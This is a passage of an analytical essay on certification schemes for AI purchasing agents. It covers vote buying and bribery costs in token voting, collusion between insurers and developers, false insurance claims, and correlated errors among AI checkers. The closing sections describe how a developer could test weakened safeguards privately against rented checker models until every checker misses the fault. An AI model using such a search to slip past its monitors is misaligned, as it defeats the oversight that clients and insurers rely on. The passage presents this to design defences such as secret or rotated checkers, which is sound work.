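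Cryptographers have designed voting systems that resist vote buying, but these rely on a trusted process for creating voters' secret keys. On an open blockchain, people create their own keys and can do so inside the buyer's program. A certification scheme with a known list of jurors could issue the keys itself. The developer and its clients would then have to trust the issuer, and token voting was supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

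The 2018 post included a working contract for buying votes openly, but only a design for buying them secretly. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built two working prototypes for secret vote buying. They don't consider it a current threat because a few large holders decide most votes in today's DAOs, so a briber could simply approach them. UMA's votes are concentrated enough to make this a concern.

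Austgen and colleagues also prove that the risk of large-scale bribery rises as votes spread over more people with different interests. Spreading out UMA's votes would therefore reduce the danger from concentrated voting power but increase the risk of bribery. Open vote buying is already a business, and DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* lists platforms such as LobbyFi and Event Horizon.

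### How much it costs to capture a vote

A vote is safe only if capturing it costs more than the attacker gains. Suppose 1,000 people each hold $10,000 of a token that carries votes. An attacker who buys just over half the tokens spends about $5 million, and loses about $2.5 million if a corrupt verdict halves the token's price. That loss is far too large to justify saving one $40,000 bond, but an attacker might accept it if the same vote decided 100 such cases at once, with $4 million at stake.

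Bribery can be much cheaper than buying the tokens because a small holder knows that their vote will probably not change the result. If each holder demanded the full $5,000 they would lose from a halved price, a majority would again cost $2.5 million. But a holder who thinks their vote has a 1% chance of changing the result loses only $50 on average by voting dishonestly, so the attacker can buy a majority for about $25,000, which is less than one developer's bond.

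Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, studies blockchains that rely on miners, the operators who compete to add new records. The economist Eric Budish had argued that bribing miners to attack such a blockchain would cost at most what they would lose if the attack succeeded. Newman proves that the bribes can cost much less, because each small miner barely affects the attack's chances and other people bear most of the damage.

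Outside bets weaken the condition further. An attacker who has also bet $5 million on a fall in the token's price makes $2.5 million when the price halves, which cancels the loss on the tokens. The attacker might also own a business that competes with the developer, or hold shares in a prediction market about the verdict. A scheme can limit the total value of the bonds awaiting a vote, but it can't detect those interests. Rahman and colleagues conclude that token votes can fail when an attacker's outside gains exceed the value securing the system. They add that a successful attack may lower the token's price and make the next attack cheaper.

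In *STAKESURE* (2024), a paper on blockchain security, Soubhik Deb, Robert Raynor and Sreeram Kannan propose using an attacker's confiscated stake to compensate users who bought cover against an attack, instead of burning it. The amount of cover users buy also shows how much stake the system needs. A client of the purchasing agent could buy $500,000 of cover against a corrupt verdict, and nobody would have to guess what an attacker might gain.

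Taking the stakes of voters who cheat would be hard in disputes about certificates, because someone has to prove the cheating first. On a blockchain, two contradictory signed statements can prove it. A juror who wrongly accepts a subsidiary as an approved supplier signs only one statement, and may have made an honest mistake.

In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), Budish, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden study when a blockchain protocol can make an attack expensive without also hurting honest participants. They prove that no protocol can do this against an attacker with at least a third of the resources if messages can be delayed unpredictably. If messages arrive on time and stakeholders reliably stay active, a proof-of-stake protocol can do it as long as the attacker has less than two thirds of the resources.

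### Insurers that pass bad agents

An insurer that certifies an agent and pays all claims against it is hard to bribe. If dropping safeguards saves the developer $20,000 a year but adds $45,000 to the insurer's expected claims, no bribe would leave both better off.

Collusion can become profitable when the insurer bears only part of the loss. If the insurer's share of each claim is below about 44% ($20,000 ÷ $45,000), the developer and insurer can both profit from a false certificate. An insurer that passes half of every claim to a reinsurer bears $22,500 of the extra cost, just above the $20,000 threshold. If the policy instead pays at most $100,000, the insurer's extra cost is only $9,000. The developer could then pay the insurer $15,000 to overlook the missing safeguards, and both would gain while the client bore most of the loss from any breach.

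Clients can insist that the policy cover the full loss and that the insurer pay more than half of each claim itself. An insurer that pays a larger share itself needs more capital, charges more and is more likely to fail when many claims arrive together. Hu and Chen leave collusion between insurers and agents as an open problem, and suggest reinsurance, reputation and outside challenges as possible defences. Reinsurance protects clients if the insurer can't pay, but it also reduces the insurer's own share of losses, which weakens its incentive to be honest.

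In a design where the insurer can read the agent's private logs, a dishonest insurer could help the developer hide logs that would prove a client's claim. The contract could treat missing logs as evidence for the client, or require an independent company to keep a copy, though this would give one more organisation access to the developer's and client's private data.

A corrupt adjudicator could let an insurer wrongly refuse to pay. P2P Foundation's *Kleros* page quotes Buterin on public concerns about the fairness of rulings, after people tried to claim from smart-contract insurers. The best-known case arose from a small question of wording. Such complaints are a reason to look at who voted, but people also complain after losing fairly, and the page offers no proof of collusion.

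### False claims by the insured

A client and a developer can also cheat an honest insurer. The client's purchasing agent pays $500,000 to a supplier that the two secretly own, the client reports a breach, and the insurer pays $500,000. The bank's record of the payment is genuine, but it doesn't show who controls the supplier. With a $200,000 deductible, the two still make a profit of $300,000.

Ingela Alger and Albert Ma studied a similar problem in *Moral Hazard, Insurance, and Some Collusion* (2003), a theoretical model of insurance in which only some providers will help a customer file a false claim. Good cover compensates people for their losses, but it also makes false claims worth filing. If few providers are dishonest, an insurer may do better to tolerate some false claims than to give everyone worse cover.

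The same reasoning applies to investigations. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, receives ten real claims a year and can investigate each for $20,000, which adds about $200 to the cost of each policy. If one pair in 1,000 files a false claim each year, false claims cost $500 per policy, so investigating every claim is worthwhile if it prevents more than 40% of the false ones. If only one pair in 5,000 files one, false claims cost $100 per policy and paying them is cheaper than investigating. The insurer should still investigate some claims at random, because more pairs would cheat if they knew it never did.

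A developer and its client have less to gain from colluding when the developer forfeits its bond to the client, since the money comes from one of them. Pooled bonds restore the incentive to collude, because the other members of the pool pay.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Checkers can all miss a fault without colluding. Suppose each AI checker misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, three checkers will all miss the same fault less than 1% of the time. Now suppose the checkers all give the same answer, right or wrong, on some share of faults and err independently on the rest. That share equals the correlation between any two checkers' mistakes.

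| Number of checkers | No correlation | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.6% | 12% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 18.0% |

The figures are the chance that every checker misses a fault. With a correlation of 0.5, the second checker reduces that chance by eight percentage points and the third by less than two. Hiring more checkers can't reduce it below 10%.

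Such correlation seems common among AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Both papers used benchmark questions, so correlation could be higher or lower in inspections of spending safeguards. Kota's trial of three models on Kalshi questions also suggests correlation.

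Paying checkers to agree with one another makes shared errors harder to see, since two copies of one model can agree and earn full pay while missing the same fault. Rahman and colleagues note that payment schemes with formal guarantees of truthful reports can fail if the voters rely on the same source of information.

A dishonest developer can also look for faults that all the checkers miss. If the checkers use models that anyone can rent, the developer can privately test different ways of weakening its safeguards on the same models and choose one that they all miss. If 10% of faults escape every checker, it would need about ten tries on average. The checkers' average accuracy is then no guide to their chance of catching this developer. Keeping the choice of checkers secret, or changing them without notice, makes such a search harder.

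It also helps to choose a second checker that finds the faults the first one misses, even if it is less accurate overall. Suppose the first AI checker misses 20 of 100 planted faults. A similar model misses only 15, but 14 of them are among those 20, so the two together miss 14. A simple program that sends fake invoices misses 40, but only eight of them are among the 20, so adding it instead leaves eight undetected. The scheme's operators would need about 400 planted faults to be reasonably sure that a difference of this size wasn't luck, and they would have to repeat the comparison when the checkers' models changed.
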